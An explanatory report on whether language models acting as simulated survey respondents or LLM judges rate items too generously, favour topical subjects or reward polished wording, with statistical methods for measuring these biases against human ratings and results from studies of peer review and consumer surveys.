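# Positivity, recency and articulation biases in survey respondents simulated by language models

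## What is a simulated survey respondent, and which biases are at issue?

A simulated survey respondent, or synthetic respondent, is a language model asked to answer a survey question as a person would. Language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A researcher describes a person to the model, shows it an item such as an essay, a product idea or a scientific paper, and asks what rating that person would give. Several hundred answers cost little and arrive within minutes, and their average looks like the result of an ordinary survey.

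The average of simulated ratings may differ from the average real people would have produced. A model may score nearly everything too high (the positivity effect), favour items on recent topics more than people do (the recency effect), or give too much credit for polished and confident writing (the articulation effect).

### How a synthetic survey runs

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, describes the procedure in some detail. The researchers started from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had each looked at one idea for a personal-care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. For each participant, they created a synthetic counterpart with the same age, gender, income and other characteristics that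 the survey had recorded. They showed the model the same slide the participant had seen and asked it the same question. Because a model's output varies between calls, they averaged two answers per synthetic participant, then averaged across all the synthetic participants in a survey to get the product's mean rating.

A prompt of this kind might read as follows (the persona and the product are invented):

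> You are taking part in a consumer survey. You are a 46-year-old woman living in Ohio. You drive a school bus, and your household earns about $48,000 a year. Answer as this person would.
>
> Product: a body wash in a refillable aluminium bottle, in three scents, at $9.
>
> How likely are you to buy this product? Reply with one number from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes).

The opening lines are the persona prompt, and the body wash is the item. The last line is a request for a direct rating, in which the model gives a number immediately. Researchers can also collect a text-first rating by letting the model answer in words and then converting the words into a number.

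Each call to the model normally starts with no trace of earlier calls. A panel of 300 synthetic respondents is therefore one model called 300 times with different descriptions at the top of the prompt. Averaging the answers makes sense if each call works like a draw from the range of opinions in the population. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) disputes that this holds for models given extra training to follow instructions. In its example, a model asked in a single call to describe the spread of opinion correctly gave a 70 to 30 split between two answers, but pooling its separate answers did not reproduce that split. If the paper is right, more calls will make the average steadier but no closer to the human average.

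### Where the practice came from and who uses it

The idea took hold with *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. From the records of participants in American political surveys, they wrote short first-person backstories, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had the model continue the text. They called the resulting panel a silicon sample. Its usability depends on what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the links between background, ideas and attitudes in the model match those in real groups. In one test, the model listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as human participants had done earlier. About 2,900 people then read human and machine lists without labels. They judged 61.7% of the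 human lists and 61.2% of the machine lists to be written by humans.

The statistical reasoning matters for everything that follows. Write V for an answer and B for a backstory. The share of a population that gives answer V is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

with the sum running over all backstories. A model that learned from the internet has absorbed a lopsided mix of people, so its own P(B) is wrong. Silicon sampling replaces it with the backstories of a representative survey. The other factor, P(V | B), still has to come from the model, and Argyle and colleagues state openly that the method depends on the model getting it right. Suppose that a model rates an item half a point too high for every backstory. The average is then half a point too high as well, however representative the backstories are. Their own tests also stayed within American politics. Ratings of essays or shampoos are an extension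 that they did not examine.

Others have extended this work considerably, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that the original paper has more than 1,300 citations. Simulated respondents are attractive partly because response rates to ordinary surveys keep falling and bots contaminate online panels, as Peng and Yang (2025) describe in *Recalibrating the Compass*. Product teams consult synthetic users to decide which features to build first, and marketers test messages on them, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. In *Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes*, the consultancy Bain & Company says it repeated an earlier study of consumer choices with "digital twins", synthetic respondents modelled on individual people's past data, and by its own count reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes. Political campaigns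 are a newer market, and Karpas (2026) discusses simulated focus groups of voters in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*.

Pollsters have been less enthusiastic about simulated respondents. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Smith (2026) and colleagues at the center tested digital twins for *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* and found that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

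A more modest use of a model is to fill gaps in a real person's questionnaire from the answers they gave. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested this in *LLMs as survey respondents* and found that accuracy fell as the share of known answers shrank. A synthetic respondent in the usual sense starts with no known answers.

### Predicting a rating is not judging quality

Suppose a publisher wants to know how fifteen-year-olds would rate a vampire novel. Critics think it is dreadful, but fifteen-year-olds give it 4.4 out of 5 when surveyed. The correct answer for a model simulating these readers is 4.4, even though 2.5 might be a sound judgment of the novel's quality.

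An LLM judge is a language model that gives its own assessment of quality, for instance by grading essays, rather than simulating a person's response. Human ratings are fallible evidence of that quality. If three teachers overlook a faulty calculation in an essay and the model marks the essay down for it, the model is right to differ from them. A judge that departs from human ratings may or may not be wrong, whereas a simulated respondent that does so is wrong by definition, because its task is to predict them.

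Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in their position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They use the term "simulation bias" only for systematic inaccuracy in representing a group, not for biases that the group itself holds. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people has to reproduce the mistake.

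The two standards are easy to confuse. In the study by Maier and colleagues, human participants gave nearly every product a mean close to 4.0. With text-first ratings, the synthetic means were more spread out, and unattractive products scored lower than they had with people. Maier and colleagues treat this as an advantage, a sign that the model has less of the positivity common in human surveys. It may be an advantage if the company wants to know which ideas to drop, but it is an error if the aim is to predict the panel's answers. The data cannot show whether the lower scores were closer to actual demand, because the study recorded what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

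### The three effects

Each effect is a pattern in the rating gap, which is an item's synthetic mean rating minus its human mean rating. The examples below use invented numbers.

The positivity effect is a rating gap that is above zero on average across items. For example, it would be present if an amateur theatre's audiences gave its plays an average of 3.1 out of 5 over a season and synthetic spectators of the same ages and incomes gave them 3.8. One generous score for one play would not be enough. The gap can also be negative. When Maier and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for direct ratings, the products averaged about 3.0, a full point below the human figure, because the model answered "3" almost every time. This crowding around one point of the scale is called central tendency, and it can be mistaken for positivity. A model that always answers "3" rates popular products lower than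 people do and unpopular products higher, so a test with only unpopular items would show a positivity effect where there is none.

The recency effect is a larger gap between simulated and human ratings for items that are, or appear to be, about recent matters. Suppose a town library proposes two evening talks, one on the influenza of 1918 and one on an outbreak in this month's news. Residents rate both at 3.5, while simulated residents rate the first at 3.5 and the second at 4.1. If the real residents had also rated the second talk 0.6 points higher than the first, the simulation would have predicted their preference correctly and there would be no recency effect.

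The articulation effect is the extent to which simulated respondents favor polished, fluent or confident wording more than human respondents do, when the substance is equal. For example, two cover letters list the same jobs and qualifications, one in clumsy sentences and the other in smooth ones. Human hiring managers rate the clumsy letter 3.6 and the smooth one 3.8, while simulated hiring managers rate them 3.4 and 4.3. The smooth letter scores 0.2 points higher with the humans and 0.9 points higher with the simulated managers, so the articulation effect is 0.7 points. The two groups' average ratings across both letters differ by only 0.15 points, so comparing overall means would barely reveal the effect.

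"Recency bias" has two meanings in this literature. In this report, it means a model's tendency to favour topical subject matter. Survey researchers use it for the tendency to pick whichever answer option comes last in the list, a response-order effect that doesn't depend on the question's subject. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' survey answers shifted with the order and labelling of the options. Shuffling the options from call to call averages out such shifts but doesn't remove a preference for topical subject matter. The response-order effect can also interfere with measuring the positivity effect. On a scale printed from 1 to 5, the last option is also the most favourable, so a model that favours later options will seem generous unless the scale is reversed.

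### What it means for a bias to be inherited

A bias is inherited if it comes from the underlying model and appears whatever persona the model is given. In the formula above, it is an error in P(V | B) that stays roughly the same for every B, so changing the mix of personas cannot remove it. A persona-specific error affects only some personas. For example, a model might exaggerate how much students like a product but estimate pensioners' opinions correctly.

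Inheritance is also why studies of LLM judges are relevant to synthetic respondents. A judge is much like a synthetic respondent without a persona. If it rates a smooth paragraph above a clumsy one with the same content, a simulated nurse or farmer running on the same model may well do so too. Whether that preference counts as an error depends on how real nurses and farmers react, which has to be checked separately.

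One way to test the idea of inheritance is to ask the same questions with and without a persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) did this with 31 questions from the World Values Survey and personas that combined up to eight traits of real American participants. The persona made little difference to accuracy overall or on most individual questions. Llama-2-13B matched the participant's actual answer in 37.0% of cases without a persona and 36.6% with one, and Qwen3-4B in 39.1% and 39.8%. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%. These results fit the idea of inheritance but are not conclusive, because both models are small and two sets of answers can be equally accurate without being the same. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* also offers some support, since the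 set-ups that most often did better than real human data at predicting the correlations in a second human sample used little or no demographic information.

In other experiments, personas changed answers a great deal, often too much. Chen and colleagues tested four models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured how well a person's politics predicts confidence in banks. Politics explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the Pew study, reports the same tendency to exaggerate group differences. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated professionals set review priorities for clinical-trial screening. Removing the persona descriptions reduced the link between profession and priority from 0.93 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

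These results can be consistent with inheritance. Exaggerated personas push groups apart, while an inherited bias shifts all of them together, and a model can do both at once. For example, it can place Republicans and Democrats too far apart around an average that is itself too high. A persona that moves the average is harder to reconcile with inheritance. Maier and colleagues found that text-first ratings from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 3.5 with full personas and 3.9 without any, so the personas suppressed a good part of the model's positivity. (The human average was 4.0, so the ratings without personas were more accurate.) At least for positivity, then, inheritance seems to be a matter of degree.

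An inherited bias may not point the same way on every subject. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models show a strong bias and little variation on each topic, and that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. If ratings of items behave like answers to opinion polls, a model that overrates shampoo may underrate essays, and researchers would need to test many kinds of items to distinguish a general positivity effect from unrelated errors.

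## How is a bias measured against human ratings?

To measure any of the three effects, a researcher needs items that both people and synthetic respondents have rated on the same scale. The rating gap for each item is g = s − h, where s is the mean rating from synthetic respondents and h is the mean rating from people.

Computing the gap for each item separately is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall mean. Wang, Zou and colleagues make this point about personality questionnaires in *Not Yet*. If a model answers one question on a scale too low and another too high, its mean for the whole scale can look right even though both answers are wrong.

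### Dividing the gap into parts

A list of two hundred gaps is hard to read by eye. A regression, the standard statistical method for dividing an outcome among several influences, condenses it into a few numbers:

g = a + c(h − mean h) + rR + pP + error.

"Mean h" is the average of the human means over all items. R is +½ for an item on a recent matter and −½ for an item on an old one. P is +½ for polished wording and −½ for plain wording. The other letters are the quantities to estimate:

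- a is positivity. It is the gap for an item of average human rating, halfway between old and recent and between plain and polished. If a is 0.5, the simulation is half a point too generous in general.
- c is the stretching or compression of the scale. When the human mean rises by one point, the synthetic mean rises by 1 + c points. A model that answers "3" to everything has a c of exactly −1, the extreme case of central tendency.
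- r is recency, the extra gap for a recent item over an old one with the same human rating and the same polish.
- p is articulation, the extra gap for a polished item over a plain one with the same human rating and the same recency.
- The error is whatever remains for a particular item after all this.

Several published methods have the same structure. Researchers in educational testing have long studied "severity", an examiner's tendency to mark low, which is *a* with the sign reversed. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a statistical model from that field to language models that annotate hate speech. It estimates an overall severity for each of nine language models, plus a separate term for each pairing of a model with one of ten rating questions. Thirty of the 90 pairings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity implied, so a single number for generosity would have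 described those models badly.

The most closely related method is Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for LLM judges in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. In their equation, the judge's score is the human score times a constant, plus a term for each feature of the text, such as its length. They argue that researchers who want a model to match people should correct it relative to human preferences. If a feature raises both human and model scores, removing its effect from the model's scores makes the match worse.

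The value of c depends on which items a study compares. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing or arguing in various places, from 90 societies. Four models estimated each society's mean rating of each scenario. Within a society, the models' estimates were spread 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely across scenarios as people's ratings were. For any one scenario, the estimates were spread less than half as widely across societies as people's ratings were. An estimate of c from one kind of comparison may therefore not carry over to another.

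### A worked example with five essays

In this invented example, people and synthetic respondents rate four essays from 1 to 5. The last column shows what the synthetic means would be if the model had no particular bias toward recent or polished essays and only doubled the differences between the human means, using the rule s = 2h − 2.4, where h is the human mean and s is the synthetic mean.

| Essay | Human mean | Synthetic mean | Gap | Stretched scale |
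|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, plain | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Old, polished | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Recent, plain | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Recent, polished | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The mean gap is 0.75. The gap averages 0.9 for the two recent essays and 0.6 for the two old ones, so recency adds 0.3. It averages 0.95 for the polished essays and 0.55 for the plain ones, so polish adds 0.4. With a = 0.75, r = 0.3, p = 0.4 and c = 0, the regression reproduces all four gaps exactly. This looks like a clear case of all three biases.

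But the stretched scale fits almost as well. It matches the old essays exactly and misses the recent ones by 0.1, which is within the margin of error of most surveys. On this account, there is no articulation effect in the regression. The model doubles every difference between human ratings, and the polished essays benefit because people already preferred them.

The choice of essays causes the problem. In this set, people give 0.4 points more for polish and 0.2 more for recency, and nothing else affects their ratings. R and P therefore determine h exactly, so the regression has no single solution. Every value of c fits perfectly if r = 0.3 − 0.2c and p = 0.4 − 0.4c. At c = 1, the articulation term is zero and the recency term falls to 0.1. More raters would not help, because the numbers in the table contain no noise.

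A fifth essay could help tell the stretching rule from the bias account if it were old and plain but strong, with a human mean of, say, 3.6. The stretching rule predicts a synthetic mean of 2 × 3.6 − 2.4 = 4.8. The bias account predicts 4.0, because it adds 0.4 to the human mean of any old, plain essay, whatever its quality. A result of 4.4 would be halfway between the two, with c = 0.5 and both r and p equal to 0.2.

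If the essay scores 4.0, the synthetic panel ranks it below the recent, polished essay, which has 4.5. People rated it higher than the polished essay, at 3.6 against 3.4. Stretching the scale could not by itself reverse the order, because multiplying all ratings by the same positive number preserves it. A magazine editor who only wants to know which essay readers will like best can therefore ignore stretching, but a bias toward polished writing could lead the editor to choose the wrong essay.

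The fifth essay also shows why a is a better summary than the plain mean gap. When that essay scores 4.0, the mean gap over all five essays falls from 0.75 to 0.68 because the set now contains a second old and plain essay. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, and the regression still gives a = 0.75.

A real study needs many such items, some strong but plain and others weak but polished, because no single rating is exact. It also has to account for the limits of the scale. The stretching rule would give an essay with a human mean of 4.0 a synthetic mean of 5.6, but a five-point scale stops at 5. Synthetic ratings therefore cluster at 5, which shrinks the gaps for the best items and makes c too low. Maia Polo's group deals with this by placing human and model scores on an unbounded scale and estimating the cut-off points at which a rating changes from one number to the next.

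### Noise in the human means

Each human mean is an estimate from the people who happened to answer, though the example treats it as exact. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point, the mean of 150 raters is typically off by about 0.08 points and the mean of six raters by about 0.4. Six is a realistic number where experts are scarce. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared simulated cybersecurity staff with six professionals.

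This kind of noise averages out of a, but it distorts c. When there are many items, some of those with the highest human means are rated highly partly because their raters happened to be generous. The synthetic ratings do not contain this chance error, so they are lower than the human panel's for these items. Similarly, some of the items with the lowest human means happened to get harsh raters, and the synthetic ratings for these are higher. The simulation therefore seems to compress the scale even if it is perfectly accurate.

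The size of the distortion depends on the reliability of the human means, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items. Call it λ. A regression with noisy human means and no feature terms gives, on average,

estimated c = λ(1 + c) − 1.

With a reliability of 0.8, a perfect simulation appears to have c = −0.2, and one that stretches the scale by a quarter appears not to stretch it at all.

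Sunkavalli (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Judges as Raters*, where twelve LLM judges marked 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human graders had and the strongest fifth 216 points less, which looks like severe compression. Sunkavalli then turned to four sets of American essays that two trained people had graded independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's grades and compared the judges' grades with the second person's, so that chance errors in the grades used for sorting could not affect the measured gap. Compression persisted in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in the other. He concludes that the Brazilian figures are upper bounds on the compression.

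Noise in the human ratings can also distort p, though less obviously. This can happen even if a simulation gives every essay its true rating. Say people truly rate polished essays half a point higher on average, and a plain and a polished essay both get 3.5 from the human panel. The plain one's score is more likely to have been raised by luck, because plain essays are usually worse. Its true rating is therefore probably a little lower than the polished one's, and the simulation correctly rates it lower. Because the regression compares essays with equal human scores, this difference appears in p as a bias toward polish. If the reliability among essays of the same kind is 0.7, p is 0.15 even though the simulation has no bias.

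Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the general problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished after controlling for the recorded temperature. When they controlled instead for people's impressions of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Over 10,000 repetitions, they found a spurious link 92% of the time. Larger samples made the problem worse because they increased statistical confidence in the same wrong answer. In a study of synthetic ratings, adding more human raters per essay will therefore reduce a false articulation effect, but adding more essays will not remove it.

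A researcher could avoid the leak by leaving h out of the right-hand side and comparing the average gap for polished items with the average gap for plain ones. Noise does not bias this comparison, but the comparison cannot separate a preference for polish from a stretched scale, which was also the difficulty with the first four essays.

Splitting the human raters offers a way out. Assign each item's raters at random to half A or half B, and calculate two human means, hA and hB. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so whatever the two halves have in common reflects the items. Without the feature terms, the estimate is

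1 + c = cov(s, hB) / cov(hA, hB),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. With R and P in the equation, the procedure has two steps. First predict hA from hB, R and P. Then run the original regression with s − hA as the gap and the predicted values in place of h. Statisticians call hB an instrumental variable. As each split is arbitrary and each half is noisier than the whole, it makes sense to repeat the procedure over many random splits and average the results.

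Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, replicated three classic experiments with Caltech students and found that correcting for measurement error substantially changed the results. They warn that ignoring it can lead researchers to report existing effects as new ones. The correction mattered less in the study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues. When they split each society's respondents and removed the noise from the human spread, the models' spread between societies rose from 43–49% of the human spread to 47–54%, so most of the compression was not due to this noise.

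The errors in the two halves have to be independent. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) discusses this assumption for a similar method and notes that two measures from the same pretrained model may share errors. Two halves of a human panel can share errors too. If the whole panel came from a website popular with students, both halves lean towards students' tastes, and splitting the panel differently won't reveal it. The ratings should also stay in scale points, because standardising each half to the same spread before using it as an instrument leads to overcorrection, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) demonstrates.

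### Showing two versions of one item

Even with perfect human means, a regression on existing items shows only associations. Polished essays may also be longer, better organised or by more experienced authors, and any of these could be what raises the synthetic rating. Maia Polo and colleagues found that LLM judges favour shorter answers more than people do, but they call this a descriptive association rather than a causal effect because they did not alter the length of any answer.

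An experiment removes the doubt by changing one feature and leaving everything else in place. The researcher takes a plain essay and prepares a content-preserving rewrite, a polished version with the same claims and evidence. Some human raters see the plain version and others the polished one, and the synthetic respondents are divided in the same way. The bias is

(s polished − s plain) − (h polished − h plain).

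Argument quality cancels out because it is the same in both versions. General positivity also cancels out because it raises both synthetic means equally. To test for recency, the versions would differ in the date or topical reference instead of the wording.

The human difference in this formula is often not zero. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model and tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. A synthetic panel that rated both versions the same would therefore show a negative articulation effect.

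Many experiments on LLM judges don't compare the judge with human raters. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the usual definition of bias, which is that a judge's score changes systematically when an edit alters the surface of an answer but keeps its facts and logic. That definition suits a judge of quality, but a synthetic respondent has to be compared with people. If a rewrite raises a model's rating by 0.6 points, the model is sensitive to wording. It is too sensitive if the same rewrite would have raised human ratings by only 0.1 points, but not if it would have raised them by 0.8.

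A small comparison in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) shows what human ratings can add. Decompiled code is program text that software has reconstructed from a finished program. It is usually hard to read, but a language model can tidy it up. One person and one LLM judge each rated the raw and tidied versions of 20 pieces of code. Both preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the difference between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. Almost all of the disagreement was about the raw code, which would be useful to know when correcting the judge. Because only one person rated the code, the comparison can't show whether that person or the judge was closer to the view of programmers in general.

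Researchers can do the same subtraction for items that are not versions of each other, but the result is then an association again. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored work that people had produced with help from either GPT or Claude models, and members of the research group scored a sample of it. The judge was 0.33 points more generous than the humans on the GPT work and 0.15 points more generous on the Claude work. The 0.18-point difference could reflect a preference for GPT's output, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the study treats the preference as unproven.

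Such uncertainty is common because the formula combines four means, each of which adds noise. Extra calls to a model can make the synthetic means very steady, but recruiting more people is expensive. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point and 100 people see each version, the human difference for a single essay has a standard error of 0.14, so a study could easily miss an articulation effect of 0.2. The obvious remedy is to use many essays, each in two versions, which also guards against conclusions that hold only for one text.

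A measured bias may arise because the model exaggerates all human differences, not just those related to style. If people prefer the polished version by 0.4 points and the model doubles every difference, its preference will be 0.8 points and the formula will give a bias of 0.4. The researcher can test for this with a third version that keeps the plain wording but weakens the substance, for instance by deleting the best piece of evidence. Suppose people rate this version 0.4 points lower than the plain one. If the synthetic respondents rate it 0.8 points lower, they exaggerate differences in substance as much as in style. If they rate it only 0.3 points lower, they overreact to style in particular.

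For the same reason, the human and synthetic differences have to be in the same units. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as whether the employee was a manager, and measured how far the answers moved in human standard deviations. Changing the role moved the simulated answers by 0.49, while real managers and other staff differed by 0.46. Dividing by the spread of the synthetic answers would have made the two figures incomparable, because synthetic respondents used a narrower part of the scale than people did.

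### What a correlation with human ratings leaves out

Many studies report none of these quantities and instead give the correlation between synthetic and human means. That correlation is 1 whenever the synthetic means s and the human means h satisfy s = m + kh, for any m and any positive k. A simulation could therefore rate every item a full point too high, or double every difference between the human means, and still have a perfect correlation.

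In the worked example, the correlation over the first four essays is 0.995, although the synthetic means are 0.75 points too high and polish and recency may both distort them. Adding the fifth essay, with its synthetic score of 4.0, lowers the same model's correlation to 0.80. A study whose strong items are all polished can thus report an excellent correlation for a model that would do poorly on strong items that are plain.

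In real data, a correlation can miss how much more lenient or severe a model is than people. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with the human grades between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge marked 30 points above the human average and the most severe 189 points below it. Eriksson's group found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between the models' estimates and people's ratings within a society, but the models rated behaviour 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than people did, on a scale that spans five points.

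A correlation can also understate how good a simulation is, because even a perfect simulation cannot exactly match noisy human means. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), if the human means have a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is √0.8, or about 0.89. If the synthetic means are noisy too, the limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

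Maier and colleagues devised a measure called correlation attainment for their consumer surveys, in which the human means of different products lay so close together that noise was a serious concern. They randomly split the participants in each survey into a test half and a control half, and drew a synthetic sample of the same size. They then calculated two correlations across the products, one between the synthetic and test means and one between the control and test means. After 2,000 repetitions, they divided the averages:

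attainment = mean synthetic–human correlation / mean human–human correlation.

If the synthetic means correlate at 0.63 with one half of the human panel, and the two halves correlate with each other at 0.70, attainment is 90% (0.63 / 0.70).

The level of agreement between two halves of the human sample can considerably change the interpretation of a result. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, predicted the answers to 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area before anyone had answered them. When they ranked the questions by mean answer, two random halves of the human sample had a rank correlation of 0.98. The simulation reached 0.71 against one half, so nearly all of the shortfall was the model's error. For the difference between full-time workers and the unemployed, the simulation reached only 0.51, but this was the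 better performance because the two human halves agreed at only 0.55. The gap between conservatives and liberals was so small on these questions that the human halves agreed at only 0.35, and the simulation reached 0.03.

Attainment can exceed 100%, however. Two human halves both contain noise, and their correlation is λ. A perfect simulation with no noise of its own would correlate with one half at √λ, which is higher. If λ is 0.8, its attainment would be 0.89 / 0.80, or about 112%. Maier and colleagues reduce this problem by making the synthetic sample the same size as each human half, so that it has some noise too. But synthetic answers usually vary less than human ones, so their means contain less noise. An attainment of 90% may therefore be more than 10 percentage points below the maximum.

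The human–human figure also depends on how it is measured. Some studies ask the same people again later instead of splitting one sample. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that part of the disagreement between two such waves comes from people changing their minds, so the comparison understates how reliable the answers were. Dividing a model's score by a figure that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

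Attainment is a ratio of correlations whichever denominator is used, so a constant error doesn't change it. GPT-4o's direct ratings of the consumer products were about a point too low and still reached around 80% attainment. This error doesn't matter to a company that wants to drop its least popular idea, because the company only needs the products in the right order. But a school that passes everyone above a certain mark needs the scores themselves to be accurate, and a judge whose scores correlate respectably with human ones can still get many pass decisions wrong. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for the Brazilian essays and checked one of the more severe judges. Of all the essays, 56% passed with the human graders but failed with the judge.

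## Do simulated respondents rate content higher than people do?

Language models often rate content higher than people do, but not reliably. The largest gaps appear when models review research papers, which they rate roughly one to three and a half points higher on a ten-point scale. On other material, models have matched people's ratings or given lower ones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns LLM judges, so it applies to simulated respondents only to the extent that they inherit the same biases.

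### Reviews of research papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, so researchers can easily compare models' ratings with people's. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 1,000 papers submitted to the 2025 conference. They gave each model a paper's abstract, claimed contributions, method and experimental set-up, along with extracts from related work, and the model wrote an assessment. A small separate classifier then converted the assessment into a rating from 1 to 10.

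| Rater | Mean rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.10 |

The three general-purpose models, all from 2024 or early 2025, gave ratings that averaged 0.9 to 1.3 points above the human average. The group had trained GUIDE-7B, a small model, to agree with human reviews, but its ratings were still 0.7 points too high.

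The numbers in the table come from a classifier, so they show how favourable the written assessments were. A model might have given a different score if asked directly. The classifier gives a probability for every possible score, and predicted ratings such as 6.74 look like averages over those probabilities. Averages vary less than single ratings, so averaging may account for part of the low variance.

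In a second test, Liu and colleagues used the reviewer from AI Scientist, an automated research system. The reviewer reads the whole paper and decides whether to accept it. The conference accepted 31.7% of submissions, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4%, QwQ-32B 69.2% and the small model GPT-4.1-nano 17.1%. GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest average in the table, tended to reject everything in this set-up, so the group replaced it.

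Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found a larger excess at the 2026 conference. They collected 50 submissions in the version that reviewers had read, since later versions may already answer the reviewers' complaints. Each model then filled in the review form field by field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the human average was 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, averaged 7.9 each. GPT-5's scores still correlated with the human means at 0.62, while the other two models' scores were practically unrelated to them. Llama 4 Scout's scores averaged 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones.

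Newer models do not all behave this way. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models from early 2026 on 300 papers from the same conference. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks, the highest distinction. The median ratings were as follows.

| Rater | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
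|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini rated rejected papers, posters and talks significantly higher than people did. GPT-5.4 and Claude rated talks lower than people did, but their ratings of rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from people's. Talks made up a third of this sample but only 1.6% of all submissions, so the average gap between these two models and people would probably be close to zero in an ordinary batch of papers.

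It is unclear why GPT-5's scores were 2.5 points too high in one study and GPT-5.4's were about right in the other, because the model, the prompt and the papers all differed. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez downloaded their papers after the decisions, when some authors may have revised them. Revisions should have raised the scores, if anything, so they do not explain why GPT-5.4 was stricter.

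*Style over Substance?* (2026) compares three other models from 2026 with human reviewers on 504 papers from the same conference. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the mean of the human reviewers by 12% of the scale, GPT-5.5 by 19% and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 21%. A single human reviewer differed from the mean of the others by 16.5%. These figures ignore direction, so a model that rates papers two points too high gets the same result as one that rates them two points too low. They also favour a model whose ratings stay near the average, because those ratings are rarely far wrong.

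### How central tendency can look like generosity

Suppose a model has a favoured score, F, and moves every rating part of the way towards it. If h is an item's human mean and k is the fraction of its distance from F that remains, the synthetic mean is

s = F + k(h − F),

and the rating gap is

s − h = (1 − k)(F − h).

The gap is positive for items that people rate below F and negative for items they rate above it. In this invented example, people and a model rate six recipes from 1 to 5. The model's favoured score, F, is 3, and k is one half.

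| Recipe | Human mean | Synthetic mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune curry | 1.4 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Beetroot cake | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Egg salad | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Lentil soup | 3.4 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Fish pie | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Plum tart | 4.6 | 3.8 | −0.8 |

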